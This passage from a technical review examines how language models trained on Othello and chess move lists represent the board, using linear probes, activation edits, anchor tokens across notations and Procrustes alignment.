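A line can still get three of the four rows right, which would identify 75% of disc colours if the rows were equally common, but training doesn't find such a line. In that balanced case, $c$ has zero correlation with both $m$ and $p$, and the probe's loss is lowest when $a$, $b$ and $d$ are all zero. The probe then gives each colour a probability of one half, which is the coin-flipping probe with an error of about 23.5%. The cases are not perfectly balanced in real games, which may explain why the probes of Li and colleagues did slightly better.

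A nonlinear probe can still recover colour from $m$ and $p$, and the model does seem to store $p$. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained linear probes that identified whose turn it was more than 99% of the time. The nonlinear results of Li and colleagues therefore correctly showed that the activations determine each disc's colour, but they did not show that the model had a nonlinear code for the board.

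A model could make colour linear by computing the product and storing it along another direction. One MLP layer is enough, but this would take up to 64 more directions. It also wouldn't improve the predictions, because the tokens never name a colour, and switching every disc's colour and the player to move leaves the same squares legal, now and for the rest of the game. Storing colour might help with a different serialization or game. If each game ended with a token for the winning colour, for example, the model would need to compute which discs were black to predict that token.

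Colour could also become linear if the model used different directions on the two players' turns. Let $u$ equal $m$ on Black's turns and 0 otherwise, and let $v$ equal $m$ on White's turns and 0 otherwise. A linear probe could then read the relative label as $u + v$ and the colour as $u - v$. The failure of the colour probes therefore reflects the model as well as the labels, and implies that Othello-GPT largely reuses the same directions for both players.

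Experimenters can also remove the problem by reading activations only when Black is to move. Then $p$ is constant, and colour is equivalent to the relative label. According to Baldwin, Nanda first demonstrated linear probes this way, training them only on alternating moves.

### Alternating attention and skipped turns

The order of the moves gives a model a simple way to work out relative labels. At any token, the opponent of the player to move placed the latest disc and those two and four tokens earlier, while the player to move placed those one, three and five tokens earlier. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that follow this pattern, some attending only to "my" moves and others only to "your" moves. Hazineh and colleagues placed about 62% of the first layer's attention heads in these two groups, and nearly all of those in the third and fourth layers.

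Such a head selects moves by their distance from the current token, so its output always represents the squares where the player to move has placed discs, or always those where the opponent has. A head that always picked the odd-numbered tokens would collect Black's moves instead, and the later layers would have to combine them with whose turn it is to find the legal moves.

These heads carry information about who placed a disc but not who owns it now. In the string `C5 C4`, they would miss both discs that changed colour. The rest of the network has to compute the flips, which is consistent with accuracy rising gradually from 90.9% to 99.6%. Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. At the best layer, these reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed flips and false alarms, of 97.1 out of 100.

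Identifying empty squares takes much less computation, because a square outside the centre is empty exactly when its token hasn't appeared. A linear probe for empty squares was 76.8% accurate before the first attention step and 98.9% accurate after it, before any MLP had run.

A skipped turn breaks the alternating pattern. The 60-token vocabulary has no token for a pass, so if White can't move after Black plays token 49, Black also plays token 50 and nothing in the string marks the skipped turn. White moves next, but its earlier moves, at tokens 48, 46 and so on, are now an even number of tokens back from token 50, where the alternating pattern would put Black's. To identify who played each move, a model has to infer that White had no legal move, which depends on the whole board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) avoids this problem by including "pass" among the possible moves.

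Skipped turns also affect the labels. Nanda and colleagues defined "mine" and "yours" by odd and even positions, so a single pass would reverse the two labels. A model that tracked the turn correctly would then be marked wrong on every disc. Passes come mostly late in the game, so this could explain part of the late drop in probe accuracy they reported. Baldwin avoided this problem by labelling each board by the player to move. Baldwin's vocabulary includes a pass token, but the description of one colour placing two discs in a row suggests that the games didn't use it.

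Baldwin's turn probe is over 99% accurate, but this doesn't prove that the model handles passes, which are so rare that counting odd and even tokens would probably score nearly as well. In a more revealing test, Baldwin added the direction for "Black to play" after the first layer when it was White's turn. Over the next few layers the model rebuilt its board with the discs' owners changed, then predicted moves for Black. The rebuilt board contained mistakes, and in Baldwin's example the model gave two illegal moves as much probability as the legal ones. The model therefore uses its record of the turn to determine who owns each disc, though the mistakes suggest that it also uses other information, perhaps the token positions.

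*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) divided illegal moves into playing on an occupied square, playing where no disc is trapped, and playing out of turn. An out-of-turn move would have been legal for the other player, so a model that missed a pass would tend to predict such moves. Linear probes at the fifth layer could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and the three kinds of illegal move from each other. The total probability the model gave to illegal moves rose over the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The error rate of 0.01% is lower because it counts only the model's top prediction. Skipped turns may contribute to the rise in probability, as may the longer history of flips that the model has to resolve late in a game.

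### Changing the board inside the model

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in its activations and compared the new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each missing legal move and each illegal move predicted in its place as an error. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position. Editing the activations by gradient descent through nonlinear probes reduced this to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the same method reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer because the network otherwise restored the original disc from information they hadn't changed.

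With relative labels, a much simpler edit was equally effective. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream at each layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, w_{\text{mine}}.$$

This left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and left 0.02 errors. If the linear probe had only found something correlated with the real board, editing along its directions would be unlikely to produce the right legal moves so consistently.

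The edits can change squares other than the target. When Baldwin flipped the disc on A1 in one position, the neighbouring disc on B2 flipped too, and the model then predicted moves that fitted the board with both discs flipped. Either the model's directions for the two squares overlap, or the probe had learned that neighbouring discs tend to have the same owner.

A model may also use information at a different layer from the one where a probe is most accurate. When Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, the edits worked best in the middle layers and had almost no effect in the last two, where linear probes were most accurate. Baldwin replaced the whole residual stream at the last token with a vector built from another game's board. This worked best after layers four and five, while probe accuracy peaked at layer six. The model has probably already used the board to choose its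 moves by the last layers.

Very small networks show the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. Hazineh and colleagues found that a transformer with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves 94.9% of the time. A linear probe recovered the board from this model about as well as from the first layer of the larger models, but editing that board had no useful effect on the predictions. This is probably because only a linear output step follows the single layer, and a weighted sum of the squares' contents can't check whether a line of enemy discs ends in one of the player's own. The small model must therefore compute its moves alongside the board rather than from it. Four layers with one head each were enough for the edits to work as they do in the full model.

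Even the full model doesn't always need to work out the whole board before it finds the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, it often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, increasingly so towards the end of the game. They suggest that a simpler rule may be enough when most of the remaining empty squares are legal. The board still matters at that stage, since edits to positions after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

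Other architectures also learn the game from move lists. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, then aligned their final-layer features across models and reported matching accuracies of up to 99%. This suggests that the features depend more on the game and its serialization than on the particular network. But models can share features that a linear probe can't read, and Yuan and Søgaard didn't test which squares' contents were linearly decodable. The evidence for relative coding therefore still comes mainly from Othello-GPT and its close copies.

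### Which square and which colour

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and its contents. It treats "mine on D4" and "mine on D5" as unrelated, though they share a colour and the squares are neighbours. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for the shared parts. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square $s$, a vector $f_c$ for each of the three possible contents $c$, and a linear map $M$ that turns the activation $h$ into a matrix $B$. It then computes a score for each combination:

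$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B\, f_c, \qquad B = M(h).$$

The tensor product of a square's vector and a colour's vector is a table of every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. A sum of these products records which colour goes with which square, unlike a plain sum of the separate vectors. After training, each score is still a weighted sum of the activations, so this is a linear probe, but one that must build all 192 directions from 64 square vectors and three content vectors.

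When each square vector has 64 dimensions, the restriction doesn't limit the probe, and the method only rewrites the ordinary one. With 52 dimensions for squares and two for contents, it still reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the ordinary probe. When Lee and colleagues compressed the ordinary probe to the same number of parameters with a standard method that ignores squares and colours, its accuracy fell to 85%.

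The smaller probe decodes the board using a matrix of 52 × 2 = 104 numbers. Giving every square two dimensions of its own would take 128, so in this probe the squares must share some. This differs from the ideal factored representation in belief-state theory, where the parts share no dimensions. The sharing is also consistent with Baldwin's accidental flip of B2, although the overlap could come from the probe itself.

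The learned vectors also reflect the shape of the board, which the move list never describes. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a typical square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on real boards that they had encoded with random vectors, the figure was 24%, so part of the pattern comes from how discs tend to be arranged in Othello, and the rest seems to come from the model.

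One of the two content dimensions mostly separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated mine from yours. Edits based on these parts changed the predicted moves as reliably as edits with ordinary linear directions. Lee and colleagues show that Othello-GPT's linear directions can be broken down into separate square and colour vectors multiplied together, but they don't claim that the model itself stores and multiplies such vectors.

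### A board built from local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the model computes its linear board representation by combining many small rules, each tied to a particular part of the board, rather than by applying the general rules of Othello as a short program would. For example, one neuron in the second layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" when A4 was the latest move and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule doesn't carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The neuron also fires by mistake when B4 or C4 belongs to the player to move, and later layers have to correct the result.

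They found similar specialisation where the model chooses its moves. Othello has 1,036 arrangements of discs that make a move to a particular square legal. In three of the later layers, neurons that each respond to a single move detected about 75% of these arrangements almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and barely affected other moves. The effect of any one neuron is small, as expected if many rules contribute to each prediction. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* also describes the flips with separate rules, each for a given square, direction and number of discs. These rules refer to "mine" and "yours", so the local computation appears to use relative coding as well.

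It is less clear whether this counts against an algorithm. Lin and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model has also learned a compact procedure. A commenter on their post wrote that a program with a few simple loops would also look like a mass of unrelated checks if all its steps ran at once. A transformer has to work roughly this way. Updating the board move by move could take up to 60 steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also can't start from the finished board at the previous token, because that board is ready only in a late layer, too late to help build the current one. At each position, the model has to reconstruct the board largely from the moves and partial results. The serialization creates much of this difficulty, since a string that listed the whole board after every move would let the model copy most squares.

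The objection concerns how the model computes its board and doesn't undermine the probing results. Lin and colleagues used linear probes for "mine" and "yours" to discover what the neurons do, and the interventions show that later layers respond to the board however it was computed. The objection does weaken the inference from a linearly represented board to a general understanding of the game. A model that relies on rules for particular squares could represent the board accurately in ordinary games and still fail in rare positions where its rules conflict.

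## Othello again, with the tokens renamed or split

Othello-GPT learned the game from a single notation, so its linear representation of the board might depend on that choice of tokens. Changing only the tokens while keeping the game fixed tests this directly. Renaming them is the mildest change, and it should make no difference in a model that sees one notation. Every token starts as a random vector, so swapping the names of the tokens for C5 and F4 leaves the learning problem the same. Renaming is informative when one model learns the game in two notations at once, because the model could represent the board along the same directions for both or along different ones.

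### One move in three vocabularies

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, treated each notation as a language. They took the 20 million random games that Li and colleagues had used, wrote each one in a randomly chosen language, and trained networks with Othello-GPT's architecture to predict the next token. They designed three types of vocabulary, which write a move to b1 as follows:

| Vocabulary | The move b1 | Rule |
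|---|---|---|
| Atomic | `b1` | one token per move |
| Split | `b1₁ b1₂ b1₃` | one to three tokens, which no other move uses |
| Compositional | `b 1` | one token for the letter and one for the number |

Two atomic languages use different tokens for b1, and nothing in the strings links the two tokens. Only the compositional vocabulary shows that b1 and b2 have something in common, because both begin with the same token.

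Hua and colleagues tested whether two languages share a representation of the board by training a probe on games in one language and running it, unchanged, on games in the other. The probes were nonlinear and classified each square as black, white or empty. Their input was the activations after the sixth layer, at the last token of each move.

In a model trained on two languages with no tokens in common, a probe classified 96.5% of squares correctly on the language it was trained on and 52.7% on the other. Roughly half of all squares are empty over a full game, so a probe that always predicted "empty" would have done nearly as well on the other language. Accuracy there did not exceed 57.8% at any layer, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the failure.

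Interventions gave the same result. Hua and colleagues repeated the disc edits of Li and colleagues. Edits made with a probe trained on the language of the game left 0.28 errors per position, while edits made with the other language's probe left 2.75, about the same as with no edit.

### Anchor tokens

The outcome changed when the two languages shared a few "anchor" tokens, which mean the same thing in both. The table shows the percentage of board squares that a probe trained on one language read correctly in the other, averaged over three training runs.

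| Languages | No anchors | 1 anchor | 2 anchors | 4 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic and atomic | 53 | 82 | 97 | 97 |
| Atomic and split | 47 | 47 | 73 | 97 |
| Atomic and compositional | 51 | 59 | 67 | 97 |

Two anchors were enough for a pair of atomic languages, while pairs with different structures needed four. Each anchor has a single vector in the model's token table, so games in both languages start from the same vector wherever the anchor appears. This probably makes training more likely to use the same directions for the rest of the board. In an aligned model, edits with the other language's probe left 0.20 errors, compared with 0.19 with the matching probe.

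Anchors can also work through an intermediate language. Hua and colleagues trained a model on three atomic languages. The first shared some tokens with the second and others with the third, but the second and third had none in common. With four anchors between the first language and each of the others, a probe transferred between the second and third with 97% accuracy.

However, anchors are not strictly necessary. In a model trained on 20 atomic languages without them, the languages formed clusters. Probes transferred well between languages in the same cluster but poorly across clusters. Hua and colleagues found it hard to control which languages clustered together.

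A model can represent the board the same way in two languages without transferring what it learns about predicting moves from one to the other. Hua and colleagues also trained models on 460,000 games that all began with the same three moves, then continued training in one language on games with varied openings. With eight anchors, the board representations were well aligned across languages, but the extra training made predictions in the other language worse. It helped both languages only when the model took games in either language as input and predicted moves in a third vocabulary common to both. A probe that works in two languages therefore shows that the model represents the board in the same format for both, but the model may still use a separate process for each language to get from the board to the next token.

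### Iago: the same tokens with different meanings

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games each of ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and a renamed copy called Iago. The two games have identical rules, but Iago uses a one-to-one map to reassign the tokens to different squares. The network scored 0.992 on Classic and 0.991 on Iago, on a scale where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than guessing evenly among all moves.

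Chawla and colleagues call the two vocabularies "permuted" in one place and "disjoint" in another, but these are different designs. Disjoint vocabularies would need 128 tokens for the squares alone. The network has only 66 tokens, 64 for squares, one for a skipped turn and one for padding, so the vocabularies must be permuted. The same token can stand for D3 in a Classic game and G6 in an Iago game, and the model has to infer the notation from the moves. This is probably easy, since Othello has only four legal opening moves. If the renaming was random, there was a 77% chance that the four opening tokens in Classic and the four in Iago did not overlap, in which case the first token identifies the notation. The languages in *mOthello*, by contrast, were disjoint apart from the anchors.

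Chawla and colleagues trained separate sets of linear probes on Classic and Iago games, using relative coding, with 192 directions in each set. They compared matching directions, such as "mine on D3" in Classic and in Iago, by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was about 0.03, no higher than for random probes. After they rotated one set to fit the other, the average rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes rotated the same way.

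### How Procrustes alignment works

The method for finding this rotation is orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Let the rows of $X$ be the Classic directions and the rows of $Y$ the matching Iago directions. The aim is to find the matrix $R$ that brings $XR$ as close as possible to $Y$,

$$\min_R \lVert XR - Y \rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad R^\top R = I.$$

The condition $R^\top R = I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. A standard matrix factorization, the singular value decomposition, gives the answer directly:

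$$X^\top Y = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad R = UV^\top.$$

For a two-dimensional example, suppose the Classic direction for "mine on a1" is $(1, 0)$ and the one for "mine on b1" is $(0, 1)$. In Iago, let the same two directions be $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Each matching pair is at right angles, so both cosine similarities are zero. Here $X$ is the identity matrix and $Y$ is already a rotation, so

$$R = X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

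This is a quarter turn. It takes $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(-1,0)$, which raises both similarities to 1.

The match is perfect only because the angle between a1 and b1 is 90° in both notations. If the Iago direction for b1 were $(-0.6, 0.8)$ instead, it would be just 37° from the one for a1, and no rotation could make both pairs coincide. The best rotation would leave each pair about 27° apart, which is still a similarity of 0.89. A high similarity after alignment therefore means little without a baseline.

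The real alignment has even more freedom, because a 512 by 512 orthogonal matrix has about 131,000 free parameters and each set of probe directions contains only about 98,000 numbers. Chawla and colleagues also fitted and scored each rotation on the same directions, which is why even random probes reached 0.68. The score of 0.98 is far above that, which implies that the angles between the squares' directions are nearly the same in both notations. Some of this agreement may come from the probes, because both sets learned from the same kinds of boards and could have picked up the same correlations between neighbouring squares.

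### Rotating a game into the other notation

Another experiment avoids this problem by not using probes. Chawla and colleagues collected the model's activations for the same games in both notations and fitted a single rotation between the two sets, pooling all layers and token positions. They then gave the model new Classic games, applied the rotation at one layer, and scored the output as predictions for the same games in Iago.

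Without the rotation, the score was about −2.9, so the model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. With the rotation at any of the first seven layers, the score came close to the model's usual score on Iago. The remaining layers evidently processed the rotated activations as if the game had been in Iago from the start. This is stronger evidence than the similarity of 0.98, because the researchers tested the rotation on new games and measured its effect on the model's behaviour.

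At the eighth and last layer, the rotation worked well for the earliest prediction but increasingly badly as the game went on. Chawla and colleagues explain that a rotation this late can only relabel the output and can't redo the earlier computation in Classic. That can't be the whole explanation, because relabelling would be enough if the final activations in the two notations differed only by this rotation. The failure suggests that the shared rotation fits the last layer poorly, a possibility they also raise. They could check this by fitting a separate rotation to that layer.

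The results also leave open whether the model has one board that it rotates or two boards with the same shape, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. The similarity of 0.03 is compatible with either. Two boards would fit, because 512 dimensions are enough for two full sets of 192 directions, but the two-dimensional example also has similarities of zero even though both notations use the same plane. Comparing the whole subspaces the two boards occupy would be more informative than comparing matching directions one at a time.

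### Same shape, different directions

*MetaOthello* cites *mOthello* as showing that representations align across vocabularies only with anchor tokens, yet reports a near-perfect match without adding any. The two results are compatible because the papers use different tests. In *mOthello*, Hua and colleagues required a probe to carry over unchanged, which is possible only if the two notations use the same directions. *MetaOthello* uses Procrustes alignment, which checks whether the directions match after a rotation.

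In the two-dimensional example, a Classic probe for a1 measures how far an activation extends along $(1,0)$. On an Iago game, its output would depend on b1, with the sign reversed, and not on a1, even though both boards have the same shape. The similarity of 0.03 before rotation reflects the same kind of failure that Hua and colleagues found without anchors. They didn't test for a rotation, and their models may also have contained rotated copies of one board.

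Experiments with ordinary text show a similar pattern. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained language models on two copies of English that were identical except that every word fragment had a different token in each. The cosine similarity between the vectors of matching tokens was 0.012. A linear map fitted to 80% of the tokens raised it to 0.560 on the remaining 20%. The match is looser than in Othello, but testing on held-out tokens is stricter than comparing probe directions. However, the experiment measured only the token vectors, not a world state that the model computes from them.

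The directions may differ because of the vectors' starting values. When Gaber and colleagues gave matching tokens identical vectors before training, their similarity was still 0.939 afterward. If the vectors start out unrelated, little in training would make them similar unless something links the two vocabularies.

The balance of the training data also matters. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, likewise trained models on copies of English with disjoint tokens. Matching token vectors had a similarity of 0.02 when each copy supplied half the text, but 0.28 when one supplied 90%. *MetaOthello* covers only equal mixtures, so the near-zero similarity between its Classic and Iago directions might not hold for a model trained far more on one notation.

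Gaber and colleagues also compared disjoint tokens with permuted ones, a distinction that is unclear in the description of Iago. They inserted invented facts into the training text and measured how much training on a fact in one copy of English helped the model recall it in the other, as a percentage of the benefit of training on it in the same copy. The score was −2.6% for both designs, which they treat as no transfer. A shared token therefore seems to help only if it has the same meaning in both notations. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) describes a design that would test this more finely, in which two languages share either only tokens with similar meanings or only tokens with different meanings.

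Anchors helped in English too, but it took more of them. Sharing the most frequent 0.1% of the vocabulary, which makes up 11.4% of the text, had no effect, while sharing the top 2%, which makes up about half the text, raised the score to 59.9%. In Othello, four anchors, which make up about 7% of the moves in a full game, were enough for a probe to carry over almost perfectly. Linking two notations for one small board may be easier than linking two copies of a whole language, but the measures are too different for a close comparison.

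### What splitting tokens might change

The Iago experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that, when a model learns Othello in two notations, renaming the squares changes the directions that represent the board but leaves the board linearly decodable. Chawla and colleagues trained each model once, with one random seed and one architecture. A one-to-one renaming also preserves the length of every game, the order of the moves and the number of read positions, so it leaves most of the serialization unchanged.

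Splitting a move into several tokens is a larger change. In the ordinary move list, some attention heads find one player's moves by attending to every second earlier token. With a compositional vocabulary, every move takes two tokens, so the same pattern would work with a spacing of four. With a split vocabulary, moves take between one and three tokens, so no fixed spacing can separate the two players' moves, and the model has to count moves instead of tokens.

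Othello-GPT may label discs "mine" and "yours" mainly because alternating attention makes those labels easy to compute. If so, splitting each move into several tokens might lead to a different code, and a linear probe for relative labels would be less accurate. But the legal moves would still depend on which discs belong to the player to move, and this may be enough to preserve the relative labels.

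One result suggests that models track the turn differently when moves take several tokens. When Hua and colleagues applied some of their probes to a split or compositional language, the probes recovered the board almost perfectly, but with black and white reversed. Hua and colleagues counted these boards as correct because a reversed board contains the same information. A disc's colour is the product of its relative label and the turn, so the colours would be reversed if a model stored the relative board the same way for both languages but the turn with opposite signs. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and a reversal of "mine" and "yours" would have the same effect.

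With four anchors, probes carried over between atomic and split languages with 97% accuracy, so a nonlinear probe can read the board at the last token of a split move. Neither study reports how well a linear probe does there, with colours or with relative labels, so the central comparison for split tokens is still missing. Hua and colleagues also did not probe in the middle of a move. After the `b` of `b 1`, the input does not yet determine which square the move will fill. A probe at that token could show whether the model keeps the old board until the move is complete or already represents several possible new ones.

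## Chess: where in the notation the board can be read

Othello-GPT receives one token per move, so every token completes a move. A written chess game uses several tokens for each move, and at many of them the move is still incomplete. The token at which a probe reads the board therefore matters more in chess, and it also limits what the probes can show about relative coding.

### One opening in two notations

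People usually publish games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), while chess programs exchange moves in the format of the Universal Chess Interface (UCI). Here are the first seven moves of the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, in both:

- PGN: `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Ba4`
- UCI: `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 a7a6 b5a4`

A model that takes PGN one character at a time receives 32 tokens, while a model with one token per square and none for spaces receives 14.

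| Information | Character-level PGN | UCI |
|---|---|---|
| Type of piece | a letter, such as `N` for a knight; no letter for a pawn | omitted |
| Square the piece leaves | mostly omitted, with a letter or number added where two pieces could make the move | one token |
| Square the piece reaches | two characters | one token |
| Captures and checks | `x` and `+` | omitted |
| Move number | included | omitted |
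| Player to move | clear from the place after the move number | needs counting |

The two strings leave different parts of the board implicit. In PGN, `Ba4` names the piece that arrives on a4, but a reader has to work out which bishop moved to know that b5 is now empty. In UCI, `b5a4` shows that b5 is empty, but to identify the piece on a4, a reader has to trace it back through `f1b5` to the bishop that started on f1. Empty squares should therefore be easier to track in UCI, and piece types easier in PGN. None of the experiments below tests this by changing only the notation.

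### A linear board from single characters

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models predict the next character of a PGN string from a vocabulary of 32 characters, and their moves are legal 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. All 100 sampled games had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the models weren't replaying memorised games.

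For each square, a linear probe chose among 13 classes: empty, or one of six piece types for either player. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on 10,000 others. At the best layer, the probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer model and 99.1% in the 8-layer model. Probes on untrained networks scored about 75%.

The untrained model's score is high because much of a chessboard is predictable without the moves. At least half the squares are always empty, and early in the game most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a probe can do well by estimating how far the game has gone. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) removed this advantage by ignoring empty squares and pieces on their starting squares. Linear probes then reached an F1 score of 0.98 on the trained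 model and 0.26 on a randomly initialised one, a much clearer gap than 99.6% against 75%.

To test whether the model uses this board, Karvonen deleted a piece from it in each of 5,000 positions. Karvonen picked a piece the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream, leaving the input string unchanged. The table gives the percentage of sampled moves that were legal, with five samples per position.

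| Model | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

Without the edit, only about 41% of the model's moves are legal on the altered board, because it often moves the piece that is supposed to be gone. Merely discouraging the model from moving that piece could account for much of the rise to 92%, but it wouldn't lead the model to play moves that are illegal on the real board. In the edited 16-layer model, the share of moves legal on the altered board is 6.6 points higher than the share legal on the real board, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only because the piece was gone. A queen moving onto the vacated square is one example. The model therefore treated the square as empty at least some of the time.

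These edits were less precise than those in Othello. Deleting the pawn on c2 also made the other pawns fainter in the probe's output. Part of the problem was the edit's strength, since choosing it separately for each position raised the share of legal moves to about 98%. When Karvonen edited a single layer of the 8-layer model, the success rate peaked at 85.5% in the fifth layer and fell to 42.5% in the last. Othello-GPT has a similar peak in its middle layers.

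Human games also contain information that random legal moves lack. Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell whether a player's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 69.3% on the untrained version. No token gives the rating, but stronger players choose different moves, so estimating skill helps the model predict the next character. Adding a direction for high skill to the model's activations raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

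### Why researchers read at the period

Karvonen and colleagues took activations only at the period after each move number. They explain that linear probes find little information about the board at some characters, and that the board has no clear correct label in the middle of a move. After the `f` in `Nf3`, for instance, a knight is moving but its destination is not yet known. After `Nb`, it is also unclear whether the `b` is the column the knight is moving to, as in `Nb5`, or the column it is leaving, as in `Nbd2`, which players write when two knights could reach d2.

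How much of the board matters for predicting the next character also changes along the string. The table shows this for the second move of the opening above.

| Last character received | What can follow | What the model needs from the board |
|---|---|---|
| the period in `2.` | a piece letter or a pawn's column | all of White's legal moves |
| `N` | usually a column | the legal moves of White's knights |
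| `f` | usually a row | which of those moves fit an `f` |
| `3` | a space or a check sign | whether the move gives check |
| the space after `Nf3` | a piece letter or a pawn's column | all of Black's legal moves |
| the space after `Nc6` | the number 3 | nothing |

A probe is most likely to recover the whole board at a period or at the space before Black's move, where the next character may depend on any piece. If a probe scores low at the space before a move number, the model could still retrieve the board from earlier tokens. Belief-state theory, however, predicts that the board is represented at every character.

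White's read position may also benefit from extra computation. Between Black's move and White's next one, the model processes a space, at least one digit and a period, while before Black's move it processes only a space. The extra tokens add almost no information about the game, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. The published accuracies don't separate the two players, so it is unclear whether the extra tokens help.

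### When "mine" always means White

White is always to move at a period, so "mine" and "white" label the same pieces, and a probe trained at periods can't show which label the model uses.

Karvonen adopted relative labels from Nanda and colleagues and trained one group of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's. The 99.6% accuracy shows that the board is linearly decodable when the player to move is known, but it isn't evidence for relative coding, because "mine" always means the same colour within each group. The deletions aren't evidence for it either, since "my pawn on c2" at White's turn is the white pawn on c2.

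Training the same probes on both players' turns would properly test whether the model uses relative coding. If it does, colour would be the product of the relative label and the player to move, as in Othello, and linear probes for colour should fail. Karvonen and colleagues write that such probes were unsuccessful in chess, but they cite Karvonen's earlier paper, which gives no figure for these probes.

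Relative coding is also less natural in chess. Swapping the colours and the turn leaves the legal moves in Othello unchanged, but in chess the board must also flip from top to bottom, because the two sides' pawns advance in opposite directions. A pawn on e4 that belongs to the player to move can advance to e5 if that player is White, but to e3 if the player is Black. A model could therefore use relative labels in two ways:

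| Code | Black knight on e7, White to move | White knight on e2, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | black knight on e7 | white knight on e2 |
| Relative, same squares | opponent's knight on e7 | opponent's knight on e2 |
| Relative, board flipped for Black | opponent's knight on e7 | opponent's knight on e7 |

Only the flipped code treats the two situations as the same. Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and found a feature that was active in both. They suggest it represents an opponent's knight one row in front of the opponent's back row. They also report that interpretable features generally follow the player to move, so a feature for "my king is pinned" is more typical than one for "the white king is pinned".

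One feature that the researchers picked out by eye is weak evidence that the model flips the board. But if the model flips much of the board, a probe trained on both turns would fail even with relative labels, unless the experimenter also flipped the squares. Training one set of probes for each of the three codes, using positions from both turns, would show which code the model uses.

### Probing UCI in the middle of a move

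In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer model on 94 million games in UCI. They labelled pieces by colour because, in their view, White and Black play too differently for relative labels to suit chess. They trained a separate set of linear probes for each phase of a move: White's starting square, White's ending square, the same two for Black, and the token naming the piece a pawn is promoted to. Apart from promotions, each phase involves only one player's moves, so the colour labels are again equivalent to relative ones.

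The probes classified 78% of squares correctly from the token and position vectors alone and 95% in the sixth to eighth layers. The higher figure is still below Karvonen's 99.6%, but notation may not be the reason. Davis and colleagues trained their probes on the last five tokens of each game, when many pieces have left their starting squares. Karvonen included every stage of the game, including the opening, which is easier. The models and training data also differ.

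The starting-square tokens lie in the middle of a move, unlike the period in PGN. After `g1` in `g1f3`, the model has received the knight's starting square but not its destination. Davis and colleagues report only one accuracy for each layer, not separate scores for each phase, so their results don't show how well a linear probe can read the board at that point.

Their interventions gave results close to those on PGN. Deleting a piece raised the model's probability of legal moves on the altered board from 41% to 89%. A random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, so the effect depended on the direction of the edit. They also report that a probe's weights for a combination such as "white bishop" are approximately the sum of the weights from separate probes for colour and type. A sum is enough because a square holds at most one piece, so the colour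 and type must belong to the same piece.

In UCI, the model's moves were legal 99.9% of the time, and most of its errors came immediately after a promotion. Davis and colleagues attribute these errors to the rarity of promotion tokens, which make up about one in every thousand tokens. The notation may also contribute, because an ordinary move takes two tokens and a promotion takes three. Each promotion therefore disrupts the regular spacing between one player's moves, much as a skipped turn does in Othello.

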